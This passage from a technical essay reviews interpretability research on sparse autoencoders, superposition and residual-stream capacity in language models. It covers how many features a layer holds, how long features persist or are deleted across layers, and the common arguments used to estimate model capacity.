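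More latents reduce the unexplained share only slowly. For SAEs with n latents and k active ones on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted it with the formula

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

With 16 million latents, the formula gives 30% unexplained variance for k = 32 and 23% for k = 128. Getting from 30% to 23% without raising k would take about a thousand times as many latents, far beyond the sizes tested. The second term doesn't depend on n, so if the formula still held for an unlimited dictionary, 20% of the variance would remain unexplained for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128.

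Gao and colleagues don't know where this floor comes from. Part of each vector may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary can describe compactly. According to a review by Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found a similar floor of about 19% for Gemma 2 9B and showed that the error isn't entirely random. A linear function of the original vector could predict part of the error, and larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. As the SAEs grew, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size, but the predictable part shrank, as one would expect if it contained features that larger dictionaries can learn.

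There may also be causes other than missing features. A penalty on total strength makes an SAE underestimate the strengths of latents even when their directions are right. A feature that is active on most tokens adds to the penalty on each of them, so training may leave it out. An SAE also has to represent a curved representation with several straight directions, which can only approximate it.

The share of variance is also a poor measure of how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructed vectors from their largest SAE back into GPT-4, the prediction loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common scale, where replacing the whole vector with zeros scores 0%. Zeroing the vector damages predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on that scale.

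### One feature, several latents

A large SAE can also have more latents than the layer has features. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle one, and eleven more specific ones in the largest. This feature splitting may mean that the larger SAE found finer features that the model really distinguishes.

But splitting can occur even when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional data from only two features, with random variation around each. A dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. Braun and colleagues found a direction with high variance that had almost no effect on a model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction,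 while an SAE trained to preserve the output used two. The estimate of m therefore depends on the training objective as well as the model.

An SAE can also understate k, because one latent may stand for several features. Every hockey player is an athlete, so an SAE can represent both facts with one latent whose direction is the sum of "hockey player" and "athlete", and keep the general athlete latent off for hockey players. This is called absorption, and it gives the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate latent supplied the first-letter information for that word. The Gemma Scope 2 team used a training method intended to reduce absorption.

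Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct number of them active at once. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, similar to the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK SAEs found 99.9% of them on the same data. These rates don't carry over to language models, whose features are neither random nor equally frequent, but they show how much the result can depend on the type of SAE.

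### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues also asked which concepts were missing from their SAEs. They gave the model a prompt containing a concept, such as the name of a physicist, and took the five most active latents at the last token. A language model wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation referred specifically to the concept.

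Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in even the largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model probably contains many more features than they had found, and that larger SAEs might extract them.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The test covered 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the SAE with 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once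 in a billion tokens.

Zipf's law may explain the rule, as Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest. According to this law, the frequency of the nth most common item in many collections is proportional to 1/n. If an SAE with N live latents learns the N most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest of them is proportional to 1/N.

The boroughs are weaker evidence about m than they may seem. The model can list them, but this shows only that they are in its stock. The one layer the SAE covers may not have a separate direction for each borough. The search could also have missed a borough latent that was active but not among the top five.

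The frequency rule has a similar limitation, because it describes when an SAE learns a latent. An SAE has to see a concept several times to learn it, so a rare concept could have a direction in the model and still be missing from the SAE. The SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude's training data, and Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in Claude's data mattered.

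They add that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the vector as a combination of others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A borough could likewise be a combination of features for London, local government and a location within the city. The layer would then need fewer directions than there are boroughs, but more of them would be active at once.

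### Fewer features, longer descriptions

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that, under certain assumptions, shrinking a dictionary even slightly in this way at least doubles its description length, the maximum number of features it uses for any vector. Suppose that every vector is exactly a sum of at most k features out of m, with positive strengths. Any dictionary with fewer than m features that also describes every vector exactly must then use at least 2k features for some vector.

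The result is easy to see for k = 1, when each vector lies along a single feature direction. A dictionary that uses one feature per vector must include all m directions. A smaller dictionary must build at least one direction from two or more others, which at least doubles the description length.

For larger k, Peng and colleagues link each original feature to the features in the other dictionary that are needed to build it. They show that if no vector needs 2k or more features, every group of original features is linked to at least as many features in the other dictionary. By Hall's theorem on matching, each original feature can then have a different partner, so the other dictionary has at least m features. With a million features and at most 100 active, a dictionary with one fewer feature would therefore need at least 200 active features for some vector. No exact dictionary, however large,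 can have a description length below k.

The invented example with 10,000 people does not contradict this, because it breaks both main assumptions of the theorem. In that example, replacing the person directions with directions for first names and surnames cut the dictionary from 12,000 features to 2,200, and the load rose only from 21 to 22.

The first assumption is that no combination of directions up to twice the description length can cancel out in either dictionary. If each person's direction is the sum of two name directions, then Michael Jordan plus Ines Kowal equals Michael Kowal plus Ines Jordan, so those four person directions can cancel. The second assumption is that every combination of k features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. This fails in the example, where a token never refers to two people. Real text also rules out many combinations, so the theorem doesn't show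 that a model needs a separate direction for every borough.

It also applies only to exact descriptions, and SAEs leave much of the variance unexplained. A second theorem covers approximate descriptions from dictionaries too small to hold every feature. If the number of active features is suitable and no two features always occur together, an SAE recovers the most common features first, and a larger SAE recovers more of them. The theorem guarantees recovery only for features whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features left out of the dictionary. If frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the guarantee covers almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly complete, though in simulations SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

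Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually for search or comparison, so the number of features in that vector does not estimate how many are active at one token of a language model. In any case, the experimenters again fixed the number of active latents, at 32 to 128.

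About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, which would be unlikely if larger SAEs simply split every feature into finer ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance. These results are evidence that many latents reflect something stable in the models. They don't determine m, because recovery of known concepts was still best at the two largest sizes, 65,536 and 131,072 latents.

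Some latents in the smaller SAEs mixed features that had separate latents in larger ones. A latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had a separate latent for each. General features sometimes disappeared as SAEs grew and then returned. The latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate at medium sizes, where latents for particular two-letter beginnings activated on some of those words instead, and it recovered at larger sizes. When Peng and colleagues raised the active count of the smaller SAEs to that of the largest, this drop in accuracy disappeared. Setting the active count too low may therefore cause at least some feature splitting.

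## How long a feature stays in the residual stream

The number of features active at one layer depends on how many each layer adds and how long they last. Suppose each layer of a 32-layer model activates 20 new features at some token. If all of them stay, 640 are active after the last layer, and at a width of 4,096 the typical noise is 0.40. If each lasts only five layers, at most 100 are active at once and the typical noise is at most 0.16, although the model still activates 640 features in total. The width only has to be enough for 100 because a removed feature no longer interferes with later ones.

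### Fading and deletion

A direction that layer 3 writes into the residual stream is still there at layer 30 unless a component in between writes its negative. A neuron can do this if its key is the feature's direction v and its value is −v, because it then reads the feature's strength and subtracts that amount along v. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that an MLP can clear a stored vector this way, and that a parallel layer can write a new one in its place.

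That proof gives each stored vector its own entries in the stream. In superposition, deleting a feature also affects other features, but only slightly. Suppose features A and B overlap by 0.1 and are both active at strength 1, so the reading for each is 1.1. A neuron that deletes A subtracts 1.1 along A's direction. This lowers B's reading by 0.11, to 0.99, so the error in that reading shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

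A feature can also fade without being deleted. Most current models rescale the vector to a standard length before each attention or MLP step reads it, so how strongly a feature is read depends on its share of the whole vector. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length one, the sum has a length of about √L. After 64 additions the length is about 8, and after rescaling, each addition has about an eighth of the strength it would have alone. A layer then needs an output of length about 8 to overwrite the entire vector, though it can still delete a single earlier addition with an output of length one.

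Adding an output u to the stream h changes its squared length from |h|² to

|h|² + 2h·u + |u|².

The vector therefore gets longer unless u points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that outputs are more likely to point along h than against it, because each layer computes its output from h. Heimersheim and Turner observed in 2023 that the length grows exponentially with depth in several language models, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

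Old features stand out less over time because later layers write more strongly. Rescaling alone wouldn't cause this, since it shrinks all features equally. If new features are four times as strong as an old one, the old one causes a sixteenth as much interference variance as a new one, but it's also four times harder to read above their noise. A faded feature therefore takes up little capacity, although nothing has removed it and a plain count of active features would still include it.

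### Components that delete earlier writes

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some attention heads and neurons free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote, since a transformer has far more neurons than residual stream dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model of width 512. They followed the output b of one attention head in the first layer, using the ratio

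(h · b) / |b|².

The ratio is 1 if the stream still contains all of b and 0 if nothing in the stream lies along b. It stayed close to 1 from the moment the head wrote its output until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output.

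The six heads might delete the first head's output by coincidence, for example if they write in the same direction whatever the input. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the information the six heads could copy, but left it in the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 after the third layer's attention, so the six heads delete the output because they read it.

Deletion can mislead researchers who measure a component's effect by multiplying its output directly by the final table of weights. By that measure, the first head favoured "bottom" over "top" as the next word in a sentence about where something is in a cupboard. It seemed to favour "bottom" just as much when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text, so it wasn't using the sentence. Later heads were cancelling most of what the first head wrote.

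This is one head in a very small model. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) looked for deletion in larger ones by comparing the directions that each neuron reads and writes in 12 models of up to 9 billion parameters. It used cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. A neuron with a value near 1 strengthens what it reads, and a neuron with a value near −1 removes what it reads. In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones.

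Many of these neurons delete a feature only when another is present, which they can do because a gated neuron reads two directions. For example, one might delete a guess at the next word only when the context calls for a verb. The weights don't show how often such conditions are met, so the median cosine doesn't measure how much a layer deletes.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured layers' outputs instead. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and took the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. If features were perpendicular, the similarity would be zero for a layer that wrote only new features, positive for one that strengthened existing features, and negative for one that erased them.

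The first layer was near zero, the next stretch of layers was mostly positive, and the rest of the first half was mostly negative. Around the middle of the network, the sign changed abruptly, and the second half mostly strengthened what was already there.

This seems to contradict Gerstner and Schütze, who saw signs of deletion mainly in the last layers, but both results can be right. Gerstner and Schütze gave every neuron equal weight, however rarely it activates, and left out attention. Csordás and colleagues measured the combined output of all components on real text, where a few strong components can determine the sign. Neither study measured how many features a layer removes.

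The cosine between a layer's output and the whole stream can also be small even when the layer replaces many features, as Csordás and colleagues warn. Suppose 100 perpendicular features are active at strength 1, so the stream has a length of 10. If a layer deletes ten of them and writes ten new ones, its output has a length of √20, or about 4.5, and its dot product with the stream is −10. The cosine is −0.22, although a tenth of the features have changed. If the layer swaps just one feature, the cosine is −0.07, which is hard to tell from zero.

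The layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, except for the last few, also made much smaller changes relative to the stream's length. Skipping one of them had little effect on what later layers computed, though it did affect the prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers work largely independently, so the information they use must already be in the stream all at once, and the stream's width might be an important bottleneck. If so, the load may be especially high near the middle of the network. The SAEs that had fewer than 300 active latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were applied to a middle layer, so apart from the features they missed, that count may be close to the model's peak.

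### How far a written direction survives

Researchers can also add a direction to the stream and measure how much of it remains later. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did this in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and a width of 768. At 10% of token positions, Oskin added a vector a tenth as long as the stream vector, then compared the final vectors with those from an unchanged run. Survival is the cosine similarity between the added direction and the resulting change in the final vectors.

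Survival was 0.11 for a direction added before layer 2 (counting from zero) and between 0.33 and 0.81 for one added before layer 11, the last layer, depending on the kind of direction. Random directions, which no component had learned to use, survived best at every depth. Directions added early also spread more to other positions through attention.

Low survival doesn't mean the model deleted the direction. In a related test, Oskin added a direction before layer 3 and found that its cosine with the resulting change fell from 0.89 after one layer to 0.25 after nine. Oskin attributes the decline mainly to what later layers computed in response to the added vector. If the whole added vector is still in the sum, a cosine of 0.25 means the total change is four times as long as the vector. The ratio Janiak and colleagues used would still be 1 in that case, because it measures only how much of the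 change lies along the original direction.

The stream may also rotate what it carries. Oskin estimated how the model's vectors turn as a group from one layer to the next. They turned 81 degrees between layers 0 and 1 but only 10 to 18 degrees at each later step. Three layers after the addition before layer 3, the change had a cosine of 0.70 with the original direction and 0.60 with the direction rotated along with the group. These two directions are similar, and once Oskin removed the part they share, rotation accounted for only 0.065.

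So in this model, an added direction mostly stays where it was. Features the model itself uses may be less stable, since directions in which the stream normally varies a lot changed more than any other kind at seven of the eight depths Oskin tested.

Oskin also found that the layers use largely the same part of the space. Each middle layer used about 170 to 195 of the 768 dimensions, by a standard measure of how many dimensions the variance is spread over, after a few extreme coordinates were excluded. The last four layers together used 183, while four separate spaces of that size would have totaled more than 600. New features in late layers therefore seem to reuse the dimensions of earlier ones, although the measure gives little weight to dimensions that contain only weak features.

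### Matching features between neighbouring layers

These experiments follow the outputs of components or artificial directions. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) followed features in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents at each of its 12 layers. They recorded every latent's strength over 10 million tokens and calculated its correlation with every latent in the next layer. If the highest correlation was at least 0.95, they counted the feature as passed through. Otherwise, they counted it as having disappeared. They counted a latent with no such match in the previous layer as a new feature.

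More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. If every feature were equally likely to disappear, features would last two layers on average at a rate of 50% and 1.25 layers at 80%. But some last much longer. Balcells and colleagues followed one for panic and anxiety through six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. They suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops.

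The rate depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a latent has strength 1 on a small share of all tokens, and the next layer's SAE splits it into two latents that each cover half of those tokens. The original's correlation with each half is about √½, or 0.71, so by this method one feature has disappeared and two have appeared, even if the model has changed nothing. In general, a latent that covers a fraction q of the original's tokens has a correlation of about √q with it. At q = 0.9 this is 0.949, just below the threshold, so a feature disappears by this method even if a more specific latent in the next layer takes over only a tenth of its tokens.

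Balcells and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by looking at pairs of latents with similar correlations, reading GPT-3.5's descriptions of them, and judging whether both latents seemed to mean the same thing. The descriptions were often wrong. In one pair with a correlation of 0.99, GPT-3.5 said one latent was about cushioning and the other about flat objects, but the first responded to the words "pad" and "pads". Such mistakes make equivalent latents look different and could have pushed the threshold too high. A lower threshold, however, would match some pairs that are only related, such as the latents for long number sequences and phone numbers, which had a correlation of 0.82.

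A feature could also still be present in the next layer but missing from that layer's SAE, in which case it should show up in the SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues took features without a good match in the next layer and measured the size of the next layer's error along each feature's original direction. They found no sign of the missing features there and concluded that the features probably no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they split or merged with others.

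This check can miss a feature that is still in the vector. The next SAE may reconstruct the feature as a combination of several other latents, which leaves no error. The feature's direction may also have changed, in which case it could be in the error without showing up along the old direction. The 50% to 80% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of these features that the model deletes at each layer.

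Matching features by direction gives very different results. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.3. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the features in layer 0 had no match in layer 1, but only 16% of those in layer 1 had no match in layer 2. In later layers, 60% to 70% had a match in the next layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the share without a match was 82.8% at the first step, 51.9% at the second and below 5% in later layers.

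Turnover in GPT-2 small is highest in the later layers when features are matched by correlation, but highest at the very start, where Oskin also found the large turn, when they are matched by direction. A cosine of 0.3 is a loose criterion, only about three times the average for random pairs of these features, so some of the matched features may be merely similar. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found most residual stream features relatively unchanged across layers. The evidence doesn't support a single turnover rate unless "the same feature" is defined.

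### Thirteen latents for three features

Adding up the features from SAEs trained separately on each layer counts a persistent feature once for every layer it appears in. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onward. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, and all three features are still present in layer L+4.

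| Layer | Features present | Latents in that layer's SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Sum over layers | | 13 |

The five SAEs have 13 latents in total for only three features, and no layer ever contains more than three.

The same happens on a larger scale in GPT-2 small, whose 12 SAEs have 294,912 latents in total. About 160,000 of these are different if half of the latents in every layer after the first are new, and about 241,000 if 80% are new. But no single layer has more than 24,576 latents, and this is the number to use for m.

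A crosscoder avoids this double counting with one dictionary for several layers. It calculates a latent's strength as an SAE does, except that it adds up readings from all the layers:

fᵢ = ReLU(Σ uᵢℓ · hℓ + bᵢ),

where hℓ is the vector at layer ℓ and uᵢℓ is the latent's readout vector for that layer. The latent then contributes fᵢvᵢℓ to the reconstruction of each layer. It has one strength for all layers but a different direction vᵢℓ in each, and the length of vᵢℓ shows how much it contributes there.

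Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. For the same total number of latents, it performed substantially better than separate SAEs, so the layers have much in common. Most latents were strongest at one layer and weakened on both sides of it, abruptly for some but gradually for many. Many still contributed substantially in most or all layers.

Their directions were far more similar from layer to layer than chance would explain, but they also drifted considerably, even where a latent stayed strong. So the residual connections aren't just passing these features along unchanged. A feature's direction can drift even if no layer deletes the original. If a feature has strength 1 along v and an MLP writes it again at strength 1 along a perpendicular direction w, the combined direction is 45 degrees from v, although v is still in the sum.

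A crosscoder for a single MLP supports this explanation. Lindsey and colleagues trained it to read the stream just before the MLP and reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups, which contributed to only the input, only the output, or both. The output-only latents are features that the MLP newly computes, often more abstract than the features it computes them from. For example, the MLP computed a feature for words that indicate uniqueness from features for particular words like "special".

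The MLP adds its output to the stream and leaves everything else in place, so it doesn't delete the input-only features. A deleted feature would be in the shared group, with opposite directions in the input and the output. On average, a shared feature's two directions were somewhat similar, but the similarity varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that MLPs pass on many features along a different direction, which would explain the drift.

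### Crosscoder latents that depend on one or two layers

A latent that contributes to many layers doesn't necessarily get its information from many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this with crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They set the input from one layer at a time to zero and measured the average relative change in each latent's strength. If Sℓ is the change for layer ℓ, the latent's functional coherence is

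(S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (the largest of these).

The formula gives 8 if all layers matter equally and 1 if only one does. The average was about 2. Using the lengths of the directions vᵢℓ instead of Sℓ gave more than 7. For example, a latent for digits scored 5.8 by length, but only one layer affected its strength.

An average of 2 can mean that two layers matter equally, or that one layer dominates and the small effects of the other seven add up to the same amount. Either way, these crosscoders mostly don't combine evidence from many layers.

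Demou and colleagues changed the training to tie together each latent's vectors in different layers. They also hid 5% of the layer inputs at random, so that a latent relying on one layer would sometimes fail. With both changes, the average functional coherence roughly doubled. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of latents that a language model judged to represent a meaningful concept rose from 405 to 3,319. Latents that drew on many layers included ones for US states and cities, for regret and other negative words, and for supernatural beings.

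These results weaken the case for using direction lengths alone to estimate how long a feature lasts, but they don't show that features last only one or two layers. If a feature is present in all eight layers, a crosscoder can read it from one layer and still help reconstruct the others. Lindsey and colleagues designed a variant in which every latent reads from a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. The functional coherence of this variant would be 1 however long the features lasted. The higher functional coherence after the changes doesn't measure lifetimes either, because hiding layers during training favors latents that read from several layers.

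### Telling deletion from rotation and merging

A feature that seems to vanish between two layers may be gone or may have changed form. The two cases give different experimental results.

| What happened | Reading along the old direction | What else should be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | near zero | blocking the component that deletes it restores the feature |
| Rotation | usually lower | one readout along a new direction recovers the strength |
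| Merging | may stay high | the later vector no longer shows which of two features was present |
| Splitting | may stay high | several later latents together match the old latent's activity |
| Fading | unchanged before rescaling | the strength falls only relative to the length of the vector |

An SAE can make two features appear to merge when the model still represents them separately. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found two latents in layer 0 for names that contain "Life", one for organizations and one for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". When either was active, a general latent for "Life" in layer 1 was almost always active too. If a probe on the layer-1 vector can still distinguish the two kinds of name, only the SAE has merged them, but if no probe can, the model may have merged them too at that token.

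Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, developed a test for rotation. They trained a linear map to predict the stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier layer, at the same token, then checked how well the prediction matched the strength of each SAE feature at the later layer. A good match means the later feature could have come from the earlier vector by rotation or another linear change. A poor match suggests that the layers in between computed the feature nonlinearly, or that attention brought it from another token.

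For nearby layers, the map predicted many features almost perfectly, but its predictions were generally worse over longer distances and in later layers. Szablewski and Masiak estimated that about 2,200 dimensions of the stream carried over linearly to the next layer, compared with about 1,300 over ten layers. They suggest that the stream fills up in the early layers and that later layers delete old features to make room for new ones.

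Their measurements trace where later features come from, so they don't directly test whether earlier features are deleted. A layer can compute many new features and leave all the old ones in place. Running the map in reverse, to predict earlier features from the later vector, would be a more direct test. But the prediction could succeed by using related information even if a feature had been deleted. For example, a model might delete its feature for digits while the later vector still identifies the token as "7".

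Changing the feature experimentally avoids this problem. One can raise or lower its strength at an early layer, keep the rest of the vector the same, and see whether any readout at the later layer changes too. If none does, one can look for the component that cancels the feature and block what that component reads, as Janiak and colleagues did. However, they traced a head's output rather than an SAE feature. Balcells and colleagues did follow SAE features but didn't look for components that delete them.

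## What common capacity arguments count

Many arguments about how much a model can represent start from one of the four counts and draw a conclusion about another. Six such arguments are common, and most support a useful conclusion once they use the right count. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations use a model with 70 billion parameters, a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, like Llama 3.1 70B.

### More concepts than dimensions

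People often argue that the residual stream must use superposition because a model knows millions of concepts and its vectors have only a few thousand dimensions. As in Levine's version of the puzzle, the premise is about the stock, but the conclusion requires the layer dictionary m to be larger than d.

SAEs can supply the missing premise. The largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 12 million live latents. Even if the model's width were 30,000, that would be 400 latents per dimension, and more than 99.7% of them would have to be duplicates or artefacts for the remaining features to fit at right angles.

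Counting latents isn't quite enough to show superposition, because 30,000 perpendicular directions can describe any vector in 30,000 dimensions exactly, though they may need thousands of active directions for each vector. Better evidence is that larger dictionaries describe the same vectors more accurately with the same number of active latents. With 32 active latents, the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives 51% unexplained variance for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 30% for one with 16 million. So the repaired argument depends on the load as well as on m.

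The number of features a model can store also depends on how it reads them. Under the definition Shi and colleagues use, superposition requires overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. Their smallest example stores two on-or-off features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If both are rare, a ReLU decoder recovers them almost perfectly, but a linear readout can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are. Whether this example counts as superposition therefore depends on which decoder is allowed.

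*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) replaces the number of latents with an effective number, based on the entropy of their activity. If n latents are equally active, the effective number is n, but rarely active latents add very little to it. By this measure, a layer is in superposition if its effective number of latents exceeds its width.

The effective number of latents can be much smaller than the total. For example, 12 million latents of equal strength have an effective number of only about 140,000 if 300 are active on average and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, capped at 100%. That is about five times a width of 30,000, whereas the total is 400 times that width. The effective number is a reasonable guide to average performance, though rare features need directions too.

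### Six billion bits and 500 million features

Another estimate assumes that a model with 70 billion parameters has memorized about 6 billion bits. If each feature represents about 12 bits, the model has about 500 million features, far more than the number of latents in any published SAE.

The 6 billion bits are a guess. At two bits per parameter, the capacity measured with synthetic biographies, the model could store 140 billion bits, and the same division would give almost 12 billion features. (Ordinary training probably leaves much less of that capacity for memorized facts.)

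Dividing by 12 is a bigger problem. Twelve bits can pick one of 4,096 answers, so the division gives a number of facts with 4,096 possible answers each. Those facts are part of the stock, and facts share features. The 200,000 facts in the invented example take 1.33 million bits, which would give about 110,000 features at 12 bits each. The example has only 12,000 features, or 2,200 if it builds people from first names and surnames.

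Converting a number of facts into a number of features requires an assumption about how the facts overlap. For example, 500 million facts could be 20 attributes for each of 25 million people, with 4,096 possible values per attribute. Giving each value its own direction takes 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 directions. If each person also has a direction, the total is about 25 million. But if the people's names are all the combinations of 5,000 first names and 5,000 surnames, 10,000 directions are enough for the names, and the total is about 92,000.

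So the same 6 billion bits could fit dictionaries that differ in size by a factor of more than 270. Both totals are also based on the assumption that all the directions appear at the same layer, so m could be even smaller.

### The square of the width

A third estimate is that a model can know on the order of d² things, which gives about 67 million features for a width of 8,192. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a similar width, which is a guess, 34 million latents would be a sensible size for its SAE.

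A square weight matrix has d² entries, so the d² estimate is about what weights can store or compute. It is probably much too low as an estimate of everything the model knows, because the whole model has over 1,000d² weights. It works better as a limit on what one layer can add.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network needs on the order of N log N bits of weights to compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs. Dividing 70 billion parameters equally among 80 layers gives each layer 875 million, or 13 times d². At two bits per weight, each layer has 1.75 billion bits, and setting N log₂ N equal to that gives an N of about 67 million, or d².

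The agreement is a coincidence, arising because 13 × 2 is 26, which is also the base-2 logarithm of 67 million. With eight usable bits per weight, N would be about 250 million.

So 67 million is a rough upper limit on the number of arbitrary conjunctions that one layer of this model can newly compute, if it uses its weights for nothing else. The right size for an SAE could be well above d², because the layer dictionary also contains features that earlier layers wrote, or well below it, because a real layer uses its weights for many other things.

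### Trillions of nearly perpendicular directions

Ten trillion random directions, about one for every token in a large training set, fit in 8,192 dimensions with little overlap. A given direction's largest overlap with any of the others is likely to be about 0.085. For only 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, it is 0.17. These figures seem to imply that space does not constrain a large model.

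The geometry is right, but the argument leaves out how many features are active at once. With random directions and a threshold of 0.5, all 10 trillion readings are likely to be right only if at most about 34 features are active. With a million possible features, the limit is about 74. Making the dictionary ten million times as large therefore only about halves this limit, but the limit is small even with a million features.

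At a load of 100, the typical noise is 0.11. With 10 trillion possible features, even a threshold of 0.5 would give about 30 million false alarms.

The model also has too few weights to control all these directions separately, since there would be more than 140 directions for every weight.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) makes a related argument that doesn't rely on perpendicular directions. It identifies each feature by the signs of a few entries of the vector, with a median of 15 to 106 entries per feature, and finds tens to hundreds of thousands of such features in models with widths of 2,560 to 5,120. It calls the capacity combinatorial because the entries and their signs can be chosen in so many ways, more than 10⁴³ for 15 entries out of 2,560.

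This again counts possible features. An entry can't be both positive and negative, so two features that need opposite signs in the same entry can't both have their complete pattern. If 100 features with 50 entries each are active in a vector of 4,096 entries, their patterns specify 5,000 signs, so some signs must share an entry. We can't tell from the number of possible patterns how often those signs conflict.

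### More neurons than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that the residual stream's bandwidth must be in very high demand. If each MLP in a 50-layer transformer has four neurons per stream dimension, the first 25 layers together have 100 neurons per dimension. The last 25 layers have just as many, and they read what the first 25 wrote to the stream.

This is a count of components that could write to the stream. Whether there is a shortage of capacity depends on the load, which is what those components have written at one token and what remains of it. At a width of 4,096, the first 25 layers have 409,600 neurons. If 1% are active and each feature comes from 20 neurons working together, they write about 200 features. If 10% are active and each writes its own feature, they write about 41,000. Later layers may also have deleted some of these features.

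Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models, the vectors for input and output tokens mostly lie in a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for the layers in between.

A more direct way to test for a shortage is to widen the stream and see whether the model improves. This is hard in an ordinary transformer because widening the stream also enlarges every weight matrix. For a model shaped like GPT-2 medium, doubling the width doubles the number of parameters and adds about 94% to the compute, so any improvement could come from the extra parameters or compute.

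Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, avoided this by replacing each token's vector with a matrix. A component writes a vector to the matrix under a short key and retrieves vectors with other keys. Doubling the size of this stream adds less than 1% to the parameters and compute. They trained models with up to 405 million parameters and streams 2.5 to 4 times the usual size. These models matched an ordinary transformer's best loss using 58% less compute and 41% fewer training tokens, although training took 4% longer.

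The new design changes the size of the stream and other properties, such as how well signals keep their strength as they pass through the network. But Mak and Flanigan also enlarged the stream while keeping model size and compute per example fixed, and this alone improved performance.

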